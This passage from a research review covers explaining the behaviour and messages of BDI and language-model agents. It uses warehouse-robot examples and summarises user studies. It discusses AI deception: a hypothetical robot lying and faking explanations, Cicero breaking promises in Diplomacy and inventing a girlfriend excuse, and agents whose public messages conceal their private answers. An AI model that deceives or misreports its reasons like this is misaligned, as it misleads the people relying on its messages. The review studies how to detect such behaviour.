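In other words, r4 wanted to keep the corridor clear and had no belief that it was blocked. r4's owner would not want r2 to receive this explanation. The programmer could have r4 ignore the question, or answer that its goal was to warn others and that it believed c5 was blocked. The interpreter does not check whether TellWhy replies, or any other messages, are sincere. As with the original message, r2 cannot tell whether the reasons expressed in the reply are the ones that produced r4's behaviour.

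r4's reply is easier to trust if r4 does not compute it itself. AgentSpeaX uses a separate explainer. *Towards Engineering Explainable Autonomous Systems* (Winikoff, 2024) proposed this design for explaining systems made of several components. The agent sends the explainer its plans, then reports its goals, actions and beliefs as it runs. If a neutral party operated the explainer, r4 could not invent a reason after hearing the question. It would have to falsify its reports consistently and in advance, without knowing what anyone would ask. But the explainer still relies on r4 to report its beliefs truthfully. In the published design, the explainer also returns its result to the agent, which then sends the TellWhy message, so r4 could still change the answer before sending it.

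Other robots' traces provide a partial check on what r4 says. A message should appear in both the sender's and the receiver's trace under the same identifier, so r4 cannot invent a report from r3 without risking detection. If r4 claims that its own camera showed crates, the other traces can't be used to check this because none of them contains that event. Security footage could prove that c5 was empty, but not that r4 lied, since it might have made an honest mistake.

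### Finding where two accounts diverge

A full list of factors may be long and still leave out what puzzled the person or robot who asked. In *Explaining BDI Agent Behaviour Through Dialogue*, Dennis and Oren (2021) instead have two parties compare their versions of what an agent did until they find where the versions differ. Each party has its own version of the agent's trace and an initially empty record of what the other has revealed. Dennis and Oren expect that one party will usually be the agent itself and the other a person.

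The method works on a very simple BDI language. A plan has a condition, a list of belief updates and at most one action, and the agent stores its goals as beliefs. It repeatedly perceives, selects a plan and carries it out. The parties can make these moves:

| Question or claim | Possible replies |
|---|---|
| Why did the agent do A? | It did not do A, or it had selected plan P. |
| Why did the agent not do A? | It did do A, or a question in return: why should it have? |
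| It selected plan P. | Accept this, ask why, say that P is not in the library, or claim that it selected plan Q. If both plans are under discussion, a party can also say that one takes precedence. |
| Why did it select P? | It had the beliefs in P's condition, each over a stated period. |
| It had belief B over this period. | Accept this, ask why, or claim that it lacked B for part of the period. |
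| Why did it have, or lack, belief B? | An outside event added or removed B, or a plan did. |

Suppose r3 reports the blockage at time 0 and withdraws the report at time 3. It sends the withdrawal to r1 and r2, but r1's copy gets lost. r1 warns r2 at time 5, and r2, which knows about the withdrawal, asks why. The language has no separate rules for messages between agents, so r3's messages count as outside events. P is r1's plan for warning r2.

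| Time under discussion | Robot | Move |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | r2 | asks why r1 sent the warning |
| 4 | r1 | says that it had selected P |
| 4 | r2 | asks why |
| up to 4 | r1 | says that it had the goal of warning others and believed that r2 used c3, both of which r2 accepts |
| 1 to 4 | r1 | says that it believed c3 was blocked |
| 3 to 4 | r2 | claims that r1 did not believe this |
| 3 | r1 | asks why not |
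| 3 | r2 | says that r3's withdrawal removed the belief |

r1's trace contains no withdrawal, so the robots have found where their versions diverge. r1's trace is the authority on what reached r1, which means that r2 was wrong to assume that r1 knew. r2 might otherwise have taken an honest warning for a lie. The parcel and the broken sign never came up, because r2 did not ask about them. To find out what happened to the lost message, somebody still has to look at r3 and the network.

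Dennis and Oren prove that a dialogue that starts with a question about an action always ends if the agent has a finite number of plans with finite conditions. This is because each reply either settles a point or leads, within a few moves, to an earlier time, and there is nothing to discuss before time 0. The parties also may not repeat moves. A dialogue can still be long, because asking why the agent selected a plan opens a separate branch for every belief in the plan's condition.

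They also show that if the parties disagree about what the agent did at some point, a dialogue exists that reaches the cause: a plan that one party does not know, a difference over which plan has priority, or an outside event that one party's version lacks. A party can look for the cause by never accepting a claim it disagrees with and always asking why. One dialogue may uncover only one disagreement, in which case the parties have to correct their versions and start again.

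These results assume that both parties apply the rules of the language correctly, which people often will not, and that both are honest, claiming only what is in their own version of the trace. If r4 falsely claimed to have perceived crates in c5, the dialogue would end in a disagreement that neither side could resolve by talking. Dennis and Oren implemented the method in Python and printed two example dialogues, one about a robot that collects samples and one about a robot that inspects a storage site. In the second, the party labelled "human" thought that inspecting the walls had priority, while the robot's program put the barrels first. Both parties were software agents, so the dialogues show that the method runs but not whether it helps people.

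### Arguments for and against a belief

A belief can also result from weighing conflicting reports. Suppose r5 had told r1 that c3 was clear, and r1 knew that r5's camera was faulty. r1 then has three arguments, each consisting of a conclusion and the beliefs that support it:

| Argument | Attacks |
|---|---|
| A: r3 reported a blockage, so c3 is blocked | B |
| B: r5 reported that c3 is clear, so c3 is not blocked | A |
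| C: r5's camera is faulty, so its report is unreliable | B |

In argumentation theory, an agent may accept a set of arguments if they do not attack each other and together answer every attack from outside. A and C meet this condition because C defeats the only argument against A. An explanation in terms of beliefs and plans would include only r1's belief that c3 was blocked. AgentSpeaX can trace a belief through simple rules whose premises are all in the belief base, but it does not trace rules that involve "not" or a choice between several derivations.

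*Argumentation-based Agents that Explain their Decisions* (Morveli-Espinoza, Possebom and Tacla, 2020) uses arguments to explain which goals an agent commits to in an extended version of the BDI model. Partial explanations contain only the accepted arguments, while complete ones also contain the rejected arguments. In r1's case, only a complete explanation would mention what r5 had said. The paper applies the method to a scenario with rescue robots.

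According to Winikoff and colleagues, the framework of Panisson, Engelmann and Bordini (2021) translates an agent's internal reasoning into natural language using argumentation schemes, which are common patterns of reasoning. In one well-known scheme, a claim is probably true because a source in a position to know has asserted it. Using this scheme, r1 could say that it believed c3 was blocked because r3 had reported it and r3 patrols that corridor. *Explaining Semantic Reasoning Using Argumentation* (Ferreira, Panisson and colleagues, 2022) deals with conclusions that agents draw from an ontology, a formal description of the concepts in a domain and how they are related.

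Winikoff and colleagues object that frameworks like Panisson's rely on machinery that runs alongside the agent's execution. How serious this is depends on when the agent uses the arguments. If r1 weighs A, B and C before it decides what to believe, they helped produce the warning. But if r1 simply believes the latest report, and a separate module assembles the arguments when someone asks, they may justify the warning well without faithfully explaining why r1 sent it.

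### Agents that send messages to themselves

In *Can agents talk about what they are doing?*, Seidita, Lanza and colleagues wanted agents to comment on their actions as they carry them out, so that nobody has to ask. They took the idea from psychological research on inner speech, the silent talk people use to guide their behaviour. Their agents, written in Jason, send `tell` and `untell` messages to themselves. Each message changes the agent's beliefs and appears on a console for people to read.

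They tried this on a standard Jason example, in which three collectors search a grid for the resources that a builder needs. One of the collectors' plans looks like this in simplified form:

```
+!check : found(R) & not needed(R)
    <- send(self, tell, needed(R));
       !check.
```

If a collector has found a resource but does not yet believe that the builder needs it, the collector tells itself that the builder does and then checks again. With this new belief, a different plan applies, and the collector takes the resource to the builder.

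The collector does not yet hold the belief that its message seems to report on the console. The plan's context condition ensures that the collector lacks this belief when it selects the plan, and the message then creates it. The collector is not deceiving anyone, and the message helps produce what it does next, but the message omits the reason for the belief, which is that the builder has not yet said it has enough of that resource. An earlier plan in the program handles resources the builder has enough of, so AgentSpeaX's rule for rejected alternatives would find this reason.

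The demonstration involved only the four agents and the console. Seidita and colleagues plan to add a real dialogue with people. If a person asked a collector where it got the belief that a resource was needed, the collector would name itself, going by the recorded source.

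## What people gain from explanations in terms of beliefs and goals

The computed explanation of r1's warning has five factors, and the one for the cleaning robot has eight. People rarely explain themselves at such length. Several research groups have shown people explanations built from an agent's beliefs and goals, then asked which ones they found useful, whether they trusted the agent more, or what they thought it was going to do.

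### Beliefs or goals

Harbers, Broekens and colleagues, in *Guidelines for Developing Explainable Cognitive Models*, compare three early studies of characters for training simulations. A tree of goals, much like r1's goal-plan tree, controls each character. The explanations in these studies mostly cite a single element close to the action. For r1's message, the options would be:

| Element cited | Explanation of r1's message |
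|---|---|
| the goal directly above the action | I wanted to warn others about c3. |
| the goal one level higher | I wanted to deliver p7. |
| the beliefs directly above the action | c3 was blocked, and r2 used it. |
| what comes next | I was going to take the detour afterwards. |

In one study, eight instructors from the Royal Netherlands Navy played through a fire on board a ship and then explained 12 of the characters' actions as they would to trainees. Of their 88 explanations, 62 had one element and the rest had two. When the instructors chose from ready-made explanations, they mostly picked goals. For actions in a fixed sequence, for example, 51% of their choices were the goal directly above the action and 28% were a belief.

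Harbers, van den Bosch and Meyer (2010), in *Design and Evaluation of Explainable BDI Agents*, asked 20 people to choose the most useful of four explanations for each of 16 actions by a leading firefighter, a job none of them knew. When the firefighter had picked one of several options, people chose a belief as the explanation 85% of the time. When the action was necessary only under certain conditions, they chose a belief 97% of the time.

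The third study, *User Evaluated Explainable BDI Agents* by Broekens, Harbers and colleagues, used a task that all 30 participants knew, making pancakes. Each participant rated one kind of explanation for 11 actions. On average, explanations that gave the goal directly above the action scored slightly higher than those that gave the belief. But no kind of explanation averaged more than 3.4 out of 5 for any type of action, probably because a single element often explained too little. When participants could mark elements in the goal tree themselves, they chose 1.7 on average, often a belief together with a goal.

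Harbers and colleagues suggest that familiarity explains the difference. Newcomers can often guess a goal from the situation but not the belief that determined the action, while experts may think more about the overall purpose. This is plausible, but the studies also differed in their tasks and in how they asked the question. If familiarity is the reason, a new warehouse employee would mainly want to hear that r2 uses c3, and an experienced one might prefer to hear about the delivery.

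### Preferences as reasons

Winikoff and Sidorenko (2023), in *Evaluating a Mechanism for Explaining BDI Agent Behaviour*, tested valuings, the preferences for one available plan over another. Participants imagined a phone assistant, SAM, that unexpectedly buys them a bus ticket home. They then rated and ranked five explanations made from these parts:

- **Beliefs:** no bicycle was available, but money was.
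- **A valuing:** the bus is faster than walking, and SAM believes that speed matters most to the user.
- **A link to a later action:** the user needs a ticket to take the bus.
- **A desire:** SAM wants to allow the user to catch the bus.

Participants liked the combination of beliefs and the valuing best. The valuing alone and the explanation with all four parts came next, and the two explanations without a valuing came last. In the statistical model, including a valuing made the odds that participants would prefer an explanation about 11 times higher. Beliefs multiplied the odds by 2.3 and desires by 1.7, while the link reduced them by about two thirds. But the link appeared only in the longest explanation, so participants may have disliked that explanation's length.

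These figures come from a single scenario, in which the valuing also assured users that SAM had their priorities in mind. Users might like an explanation less if it cited a preference that served only the agent.

r1's explanation contains no valuing. A developer could probably make it more appealing by adding "and I prefer messages to signs". That would be false, since r1's program tries the sign first.

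### Contrastive explanations, full explanations and none

Winikoff's 2026 study of contrastive explanations included a group that received no explanation. He analysed answers from 104 people, after excluding 57 who had failed an attention check or given inconsistent answers about trust. Participants read about a pancake robot and a search-and-rescue drone, each in three situations. Software computed the explanations, which were then put into English by hand. For example, when the robot mixed ingredients by hand, the contrastive explanation was that it had no mixer. The full explanation added that it wanted to make pancake mix and to make pancakes.

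Median trust, on a scale from 1 to 5, was:

| | Contrastive | None | Full |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pancake robot | 3.5 | 3.33 | 3.0 or 3.17 |
| Drone | 3.67 | 3.5 | 3.0 or 3.17 |

The paper gives the two medians for full explanations in opposite orders in two places. For both systems, people trusted the agent significantly more with contrastive explanations than with full ones, but neither kind led to significantly more trust than no explanation. Winikoff writes in his discussion that full explanations reduced trust compared with none, but this difference was not significant either.

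In two situations, one where the robot flipped a pancake with a spatula and one where the drone flew towards a charging station, participants who read a full explanation were less confident that the system had done the right thing than those who read none. Yet when all the participants later compared the two kinds of explanation side by side, they preferred the full one in exactly these two situations.

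The contrastive answers there were rather unhelpful. The robot's answer, "I have a spatula", explains why it didn't flip the pancake by tossing it. Participants may have wondered instead why it flipped the pancake at that moment, and only the full explanation mentioned that the first side was done. Winikoff recommends letting users name the alternative they have in mind.

Contrastive explanations improved people's sense of understanding in only one of the six situations. It is also unclear whether these explanations would help people distrust an agent when they should, because both systems in the study behaved sensibly throughout.

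### When people want an explanation

An agent should not explain everything if giving no explanation can be as good as giving one. In *Effective Explanations for Belief-Desire-Intention Robots*, Wang, Calandra and Klös (2025) asked 33 volunteers about a kitchen robot that does something unexpected. In one scenario, the user asks it to load the cups on the table into the dishwasher, and it first goes to open the dishwasher because it cannot do so with its hands full. For each additional point of surprise on a five-point scale, the odds that a participant wanted an explanation were 3.3 times as high.

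Participants also rated six kinds of explanation for usefulness:

| Content | Mean rating out of 5 |
|---|---|
| the conditions that decided the action | 4.38 |
| the same, plus a redundant action | 4.06 |
| many of the robot's current beliefs | 3.88 |
| many of its current intentions | 3.34 |
| a high-level goal | 1.59 |
| a single action | 1.53 |

In the cups scenario, the user gave the robot its goal, so hearing it again would add nothing. This may explain why goals were rated low there, which seems to conflict with the pancake study.

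Wang and colleagues turned the result about surprise into a rule and implemented it in Jason. For each action, the robot keeps a list of the actions a user would expect next. If its own next action is not on the list, the robot explains the action and adds it to the list. The robot can keep a separate list for each user, since the person who gave an order knows more about what to expect than someone who walks in later.

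### Choosing what to say by what the listener lacks

Persiani and Hellström (2025), in *Informative Communication of Robot Plans*, go further and let the robot estimate how much each statement would tell the listener. The robot has a model of itself, with its beliefs, goal and plan. It also has a copy of this model, the "mirror", in which the probabilities represent what it thinks the listener believes about it. A statement is informative to the extent that it raises the probability of the robot's true state in the mirror:

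```
gain(statement) = log2 P(true state | statement) − log2 P(true state)
```

With logarithms to base 2, the gain is in bits, and each bit corresponds to a doubling of the probability. Suppose a warehouse worker considers four plans for r1 equally likely, and r1 would be equally likely to mention a step under any plan that contains it. The true plan starts with a probability of 1/4:

| r1 says | Plans that contain this step | Probability of the true plan afterwards | Gain |
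|---|---|---|---|
| "I will drive through the main hall." | all four | 1/4 | 0 bits |
| "I will take the detour through c4." | the true plan and one other | 1/2 | 1 bit |
| "I will hand over p7." | only the true plan | 1 | 2 bits |
| "I will recharge." | only one of the other plans | 0 | minus infinity |

The statement about the main hall is true but useless. FIPA's precondition against redundant messages has a similar purpose, but it is only met or not met, so it cannot rank statements. The gain also depends on what else r1 says. If r1 has already said "I will hand over p7", mentioning the detour adds nothing, so the algorithm compares whole combinations of statements. To choose two actions from a plan of ten, it checks 45 pairs.

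A robot that maximises this gain will never claim an action that is not in its plan, because its objective is to be understood. r4 has the opposite interest, so it would have no reason to use the method.

In the user study, ten participants saw a picture of a warehouse floor with coloured objects, several exits and a robot. The robot planned to collect two objects and leave by one of the exits. The participants read its plan one action at a time and, after each action, picked the robot's goal from three options or said they did not know. Across 12 scenarios, the actions came in plan order, in reverse order or in order of informativeness.

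With the informative order, 85% of answers were correct after a fifth of the plan, or about two actions. Reaching the same accuracy took half the plan with the reverse order and nearly all of it with plan order. The informative order started with the objects the robot would pick up and the door it would use, while plan order started with sentences such as "I will navigate to the central corridor."

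The study is small, and the participants knew the robot's possible actions and could see the objects and doors. In a real warehouse, the robot's model of the listener might be wrong, and a statement that the model predicts will be decisive could then mean little to the listener.

Persiani and Hellström (2026), in *The Mirror Agent Model*, apply the same idea to movement by training a simulated agent to prefer routes that reveal its goal to an observer. At the strongest setting, its routes were 1.7 times as revealing by the paper's own measure, but its success rate fell from 99% to 87%. An agent could avoid such detours by stating its goal in words, if the listener believes it.

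### Liked explanations and faithful ones

The studies measured quite different things:

| Measure | Main evidence | What a good result shows |
|---|---|---|
| preference or usefulness | Harbers and colleagues, Winikoff and Sidorenko, Wang and colleagues | people like the explanation or expect it to help |
| trust | Winikoff | people say that they trust the agent |
| perceived understanding | Winikoff | people think that they understand the agent |
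| prediction | Persiani and Hellström | people can work out what the agent is going to do |

None of these studies shows that an explanation is faithful. The explanations in the training studies and in Winikoff's came from the same kind of goal tree that controls a BDI agent. That is a good reason to expect them to be faithful, but participants had no way to check. SAM was imaginary, so it had no program that its explanations could describe faithfully.

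Winikoff's materials contain an accidental example. In two of the drone situations, the drone has accepted a request to deliver supplies, but the full explanation cites a task "to guide the first responder", apparently because a goal was misnamed. The contrastive explanations for these situations leave the task out, but participants did not rate their quality significantly higher than that of the full explanations.

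Sado and colleagues describe experiments by Hase and Bansal on whether explanations help people predict what a system will do. The explanations that people considered good did not necessarily help them make these predictions.

Prediction comes closest to testing whether an explanation is faithful, because a false explanation can lead to wrong predictions. Suppose r4 explains its lie about c5 by saying that it wanted to warn others about a blockage. Someone who believes this would expect r4 to warn r2 when crates fall in c5. That prediction fails, because r4 sends the message only when it has no belief that the corridor is blocked. But people can also predict correctly from a false explanation if it fits every case they see. To establish which beliefs produced a message, an engineer still has to check the trace, or remove a belief and rerun the program.

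### From pancakes to messages

None of these studies reports separate results for messages between agents. The finding most likely to apply to such messages is that people want to be told the condition that decided a choice. For r1, that condition would be that r2 uses c3 and r1 had no belief that the sign worked.

Other findings may not transfer as well. A message already expresses a belief, so an explanation that cites the same belief may be as unhelpful as repeating a goal the user has just given. r2 learns nothing from "I told you that c3 was blocked because I believed that c3 was blocked", unless it doubted r1's sincerity. People who read a message may want to know whether the sender meant it, a question that doesn't arise when a robot flips a pancake, and none of the rating scales in these studies covers it.

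Raising trust is also a riskier aim when explaining messages. If r4 invented a short, contrastive explanation for its lie and included a valuing that flattered the listener, the explanation might do well on every measure except prediction.

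## Language models that put a planned intention into words

Winikoff put his computed explanations into English by hand. A language model can do this instead, and it can also write the agent's messages. In such a hybrid agent, a planner or BDI program decides what the agent will do, and a language model puts that decision into words. An engineer can log the decision before the model writes anything and compare it with the message afterwards. The two may differ because the model can add, drop or change content.

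### Translating messages for people

*ChatBDI* (Gatti, Mascardi and Ferrando, 2025) describes a framework that lets people chat with Jason agents. These agents exchange messages in KQML, so the framework adds an interpreter agent that translates between KQML and ordinary language. When an agent writes to a person, the interpreter gives a language model the KQML message with a general-purpose prompt and displays the resulting sentence. When a person writes to an agent, the model first identifies the sentence's performative and then turns its content into a logical formula. To help with this, the interpreter asks the agents for their current beliefs and includes them in the prompt.

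The interpreter sends existing agents the plans they need for this, so nobody has to open their source code. Gatti and colleagues tried it on the house-building program in which an agent auctions jobs for Giacomo, but they wrote two extra plans for that agent so it could take requests. A user could then ask for a house, which started the auction, or ask the building companies for their prices.

Suppose r1 sent its warning to a warehouse worker through an interpreter like this. The language model could produce any of these sentences:

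| Sentence | What happened to `tell blocked(c3)` |
|---|---|
| "Corridor c3 is blocked." | The content and the force are intact. |
| "Corridor c3 is blocked by crates." | The model added a detail. It is true, but r1 has no belief about crates. |
| "I can see that c3 is blocked." | The model added a source, and the wrong one, since r1 heard this from r3. |
| "One of the corridors is blocked." | The model dropped the part the worker needs. |
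| "Corridor c3 may be blocked." | The model changed a firm belief into a tentative one. |
| "Please stay out of c3." | The model changed a `tell` into a request. |

r1's program would be in the same state in all six cases. Someone who inferred r1's beliefs from the sentence alone would get a different result each time. The model would also have to guess if it added a reason, because the KQML message does not mention the parcel or the broken sign. A developer who wants reasons in the message has to compute them from the trace and put them in the prompt.

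Mistakes in the other direction can change what an agent believes. If the worker types "c3 is blocked?" and the model translates it as a statement, r1 receives a `tell` instead of a question. The interpreter passes messages on as if they came directly from the person, so r1 would record the worker as the source of a claim the worker never made. An engineer who traced the belief would then question the wrong person. Gatti and colleagues warn that translations in both directions may be wrong and call for fail-safe mechanisms, but give no accuracy figures. A simple precaution is to log the original and the translation of every message.

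### A simulated child for helpline training

Lilobot is a program that plays a child who is being bullied at school, so that new volunteers for a children's helpline can practise. In its original version, it answers a trainee in four steps:

1. It matches the trainee's message to a list of things trainees might say, such as asking how the child feels.
2. It updates the child's beliefs, for example the belief that the trainee can be trusted.
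3. It works out the child's current desires and intentions from these beliefs.
4. It picks one of four prewritten replies at random.

In *Controlled Yet Natural*, Al Owayyed, Denga and Brinkman (2025) gave the first and last steps to a language model. The model now writes the reply from the trainee's message, a description of the child and the child's current goal, with the four old replies as examples. The BDI program still controls the two steps in between.

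If a trainee writes something that matches nothing on the list, the new version bypasses the BDI update, and the model answers without examples. The original version would fall back on a sentence tied to the child's current desire, such as "I want you to call my school." That reply could be awkward, but it always expressed a desire that the program contained. With the bypass, the child might mention an older brother who was bullied too, even though the belief base has no entry for a brother. To explain one of Lilobot's replies, an engineer therefore first has to find out whether it came through the BDI program or the bypass.

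Al Owayyed and colleagues first had four people check the parts separately. In 12 test messages containing 14 trainee intents, the language model recognised all 14 and the old program recognised 12. The four people also rated replies from 1 to 7 without knowing which the language model had written. Its replies averaged 6.30 and the prewritten ones 6.28, though the raters agreed poorly.

In a second study, 37 people chatted with each version for 15 minutes. On a scale from −3 to 3, they rated the new version's behaviour as more human-like (0.79 against 0.35) and had a better attitude towards the child when using it (0.86 against 0.13). Twenty-six preferred the new version.

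These results show that the replies were fluent and that people liked them. Raters judged whether a reply made sense, was coherent and answered the counsellor, but not whether it matched the child's beliefs and goal. A reply that contradicted the BDI program could therefore still get full marks.

### How Cicero turned plans into messages

Cicero, which Meta built in 2022 to play the board game Diplomacy, is an older hybrid agent, but other researchers have since examined its messages in detail. In Diplomacy, seven players compete for territory on a map of Europe. Each turn they negotiate privately in pairs, then all submit orders for their armies and fleets at the same time. Players don't have to keep their agreements. Bakhtin, Brown and colleagues (2022) entered Cicero in 40 online games, and its average score was more than double that of its human opponents (*Human-level play in the game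 of Diplomacy*).

To write a message to another player, Cicero went through these steps:

1. It predicted what every other player would do, given the board and the conversations so far.
2. It chose its own orders for the turn.
3. It chose orders for the player it was writing to. Among the moves that player might plausibly make, it took the one that was best for Cicero.
4. It gave both sets of orders, with a short forecast of later moves, to a language model, which wrote candidate messages.
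5. It passed the candidates through several filters and sent one that survived.

Cicero recomputed the plan whenever it sent or received a message, and at the end of the turn it played the latest version.

Bakhtin and colleagues call the two sets of orders an "intent". Only the first set is an intention in the sense used for BDI agents. The second is closer to a proposal, since it contains what Cicero would like the other player to do. In the warehouse, an equivalent intent might have r1 detour through c4 while r2 waits at the junction. From this, the model could write "I'm going round through c4, could you wait at the junction?"

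To train the language model, Bakhtin and colleagues needed messages paired with the plans behind them. Human players had not recorded their plans, so a second model inferred them from the conversations. Because lies would have made these inferences unreliable, the researchers removed the 5% of turns that seemed most likely to be followed by a complaint such as "you lied to me last turn". In 126 game situations, experts judged 93% of the resulting model's unfiltered messages consistent with Cicero's plan, compared with 83% for a model that received the state of the board but no plan.

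One filter was meant to catch messages that contradicted Cicero's plan. It estimated how likely the planned orders would seem before and after each message, and rejected the message if the probability fell noticeably. In a test on 1,013 messages, the filter caught 65% of the 20 that contradicted the plan, but also rejected 24% of the others. The 65% is a rough figure because the sample of contradictory messages was so small.

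An honest message can give away an attack, so another filter predicted how the other player would respond to each candidate message and what Cicero's planned orders would then be worth. If these values differed enough, the filter discarded the worst three of eight candidates. The plan alone therefore doesn't fully explain why Cicero sent a particular message. A full explanation may also have to include the messages it rejected and the predicted effect of each.

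Cicero's intents contained moves but no reasons for them. Bakhtin and colleagues found that the language model was poor at explaining the reasoning behind a complex set of actions, and they trained a filter on faulty justifications. If Cicero gave a reason for moving a fleet, that reason came from the language model, even though a planner had chosen the move.

### Counting broken promises

Wongkamjan, Gu and colleagues (2024), in *More Victories, Less Cooperation*, compared what Cicero and human players said they would do with what they did. For this they had to extract moves from free text. They annotated 8,878 utterances from human games with abstract meaning representation, a notation that records who does what to whom:

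| Utterances | Annotation |
|---|---|
| 4,412 | empty, because the utterance is not about moves ("Lemme think about your idea") |
| 3,868 | incomplete, usually because players leave out details that are clear from the board |
| 598 | complete |

They then trained a parser to produce such annotations automatically. A general-purpose parser scored 22.8 on a scale from 0 to 100 that measures overlap with the human annotations. Training on Diplomacy messages raised the score to 61.9. Further changes, such as giving the parser each message's sender and recipient and replacing pronouns with country names, raised it to 66.6.

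A broken commitment then has a simple definition. If `a` is a move that player i told player j it would make, and `F` is the set of orders that i finally submitted, then:

```
BC(a, F) = 1   if a is not in F
           0   otherwise
```

Agreeing to someone else's proposal also counts as a commitment. If Germany agrees to move a fleet to Sweden and sends it to Norway instead, the value is 1. The measure applies to promises about the sender's own moves, so it would cover r1's announcement of a detour but not its warning about c3.

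The parser is the weak point of this method. *Negotiation and honesty in artificial intelligence methods* (Kramár, Eccles and colleagues, 2022) avoided the problem by having Diplomacy agents agree on formal contracts that list the permitted moves, so a program can detect every violation. In these games, agents that broke contracts won almost three times as often as agents that never did. When most of the other agents retaliated, simple contract-breakers won less often than agents that kept their contracts.

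Wongkamjan and colleagues ran 24 games in which two to four people played against copies of Cicero, knowing that there was a computer among the players. Cicero won 20 of them. The detector flagged these messages:

| Sender and receiver | Messages | Flagged as broken commitments | Rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| human to human | 2,276 | 35 | 1.5% |
| human to Cicero | 5,151 | 63 | 1.2% |
| Cicero to human | 6,960 | 53 | 0.76% |
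| Cicero to Cicero | 13,319 | 77 | 0.57% |

By this count, humans broke their word more often than Cicero. But a check on about 4,800 messages showed that only 51% of the flagged messages were broken commitments, and the detector missed 29% of the real ones. It also misses promises of a general alliance and anything players agree on over a long exchange. The comparison is reliable only if the detector makes mistakes about equally often on human messages and on Cicero's, which may not be true because the two write differently.

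The human players also labelled 273 of their own messages to Cicero (about 5%) and 45 of their messages to other people (about 2%) as lies. No comparable figure exists for Cicero, because only the humans labelled their messages. Broken commitments can't be used as a substitute, because a player can break a promise through an honest mistake, or lie about a third player without promising anything.

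The players were poor at judging which messages were lies. They suspected a lie in 14.4% of Cicero's messages and 7.1% of those from humans, although the detector flagged Cicero less often. Receivers spotted five of the 45 lies that people told each other.

Cicero's messages may also have done little to help it win. Wongkamjan and colleagues had Cicero play 180 games against itself, in which three of the seven copies could communicate. In a third of the games these copies wrote freely, in another third only messages about moves got through, and in the rest they sent random messages from old games. The better of the first two conditions yielded 0.2 more supply centres (the territories that decide the game) than random messages, a difference well within the margin of error. Playing as France instead of Russia yielded 2.8 more.

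### Premeditated deception or a change of plan

Bakhtin and colleagues described Cicero as largely honest. Park, Goldstein and colleagues (2023) read transcripts of its games and disagreed in *AI Deception*. In their main example, Cicero, playing France, agreed with Germany to invade the North Sea. It then told England that it would defend England if anyone invaded there. Once England was convinced, Cicero told Germany that they were ready to attack.

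Park and colleagues call this premeditated deception. They argue that Cicero cannot just have changed its mind, because it planned the betrayal with Germany before it made the promise to England. Their general definition of deception requires only a pattern of behaviour that produces false beliefs in others in pursuit of some other outcome, so a system can meet it without having beliefs or goals. Premeditation is a stronger claim because it depends on what Cicero's plan was when it wrote to England.

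Cicero's design allows another explanation. The order of the messages rules out a single change of plan, but Cicero recomputed its plan after every message. It could have planned to attack England while writing to Germany, switched to defending England when England wrote, described that plan accurately, and switched back later.

This is plausible because promises counted for little in the planner. Cicero chose the orders `a` with the highest value of:

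```
expected score of a  +  0.003 × log(probability of a)
```

The probability is how likely a human player would be to give these orders after the same conversation, so a promise makes the promised orders more probable. Suppose that, after a promise, a human player would be 100 times as likely to keep it as to break it. If the logarithm is natural, the added penalty for breaking the promise would be 0.003 × log(100), or about 0.014. If the expected score is on the game's own scale, where an outright winner gets 1 and the average player about 0.14, Cicero would abandon the promise for a fairly small advantage.

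The language model could also have made up the promise. An intent lists definite moves, so it cannot represent "I will defend you if someone invades". Park and colleagues give a clearer example. After Cicero had been offline for ten minutes, it told a player that it had been on the phone with its girlfriend. An intent cannot represent a girlfriend or a phone call either, so the planner cannot have planned this lie.

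The transcript and the final orders fit all of these explanations. To decide between them, an engineer would need a log of the plan that Cicero gave the language model for each message, along with the candidate messages and the filters' scores:

| What the log shows for the message to England | Explanation |
|---|---|
| The plan was to help England, and it changed afterwards. | The message was accurate, and then the plan changed. |
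| The plan was to attack, and the filter for strategic value removed candidates that were more honest. | Cicero misled England because a misleading message was worth more. |
| The plan was to attack, and all the candidates were reassuring. | The language model contradicted the plan, and the filters missed it. |
| The plan had no bearing on England's defence. | The language model added the promise. |

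The second case is closest to what Park and colleagues allege. Even then, the filter would have selected the message for its predicted effect on England's moves, and the planner would not have set out to give England a false belief.

Wongkamjan and colleagues recorded Cicero's intents in their own games, but used them to measure persuasion. Their formula for broken commitments compares a promise only with the final orders, so it cannot separate the first case from the others. They still count an unannounced change of plan as deception, because the listener relies on the old plan. Park and colleagues also require an honest commitment to be honest when made and upheld later. By that standard, Cicero's commitment to England was not honest, whatever was in the log. The log would be needed only to determine whether Cicero planned to break the commitment when it made it.

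An engineer could also use a log to check the reasons Cicero gave for its behaviour. In another game, a player asked why Cicero had broken an agreement and attacked, and Cicero answered that it had expected the player to attack first. Its planner predicted the other players' moves every turn, so the engineer could check the logged predictions for such an attack. The language model that wrote the answer received the conversation and the past moves, but not the earlier predictions.

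## Comparing what language-model agents say with what they answer in private

Many newer agents have no separate planner like Cicero's. A language model receives a description of its role and the conversation so far, then writes the next message. It has no belief base or selected plan that a researcher could inspect.

Researchers therefore question such agents separately. Suppose language models controlled the warehouse robots, and r4 told r2 that corridor c5 was blocked. A researcher could give r4's model everything it had already received, add the question "Is c5 blocked?" and hide the reply, r4's private answer, from the other robots. If r4 answers that c5 is clear, its private answer contradicts what it told r2.

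### False answers that stay out of the chat

Huang, Zou and colleagues (2026), in *Believed but Not Said*, had ten agents running on the same model discuss one factual question in a chatroom for 16 rounds. Zero, one or three were adversaries instructed to argue for a particular false answer. The rest, which the paper calls benign, had ordinary personas such as a historian or a teacher and were not warned about the adversaries. The experiment covered six models and 143 questions from three public datasets. A screening model had rarely or never given the false answers unprompted, so any that appeared later probably came from the adversaries.

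After every round, each benign agent answered the question privately. Another language model judged each answer true, false, mixed or uncertain. It also labelled each chat message by whether it endorsed the false claim, rejected it, hedged, ignored it or was unrelated to it. Huang and colleagues paired each message with the private answer from the end of the same round. They counted only exposed turns, meaning messages sent after at least one adversary had spoken.

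Without adversaries, 0.6% of the benign agents gave the false answer at the end. With one adversary the figure was 44.8%, and with three it was 60.5%. Much less of this appeared in the chat. With three adversaries, the private answer was false in 51.6% of exposed turns, but the public message endorsed the false claim in only 19.7%. The combinations were:

| Private answer | Public message | Name in the paper | Share of turns with that private answer |
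|---|---|---|---|
| true | rejects the false claim | robust correction | 61.9% |
| true | ignores it, or hedges | silent knower, or social accommodation | about 36% |
| true | endorses it | performative endorsement | 2.3% |
| false | endorses it | full infection | 34.3% |
| false | ignores it, or hedges | hidden infection | 57.8% |
| false | rejects it | inconsistent | 7.4% |

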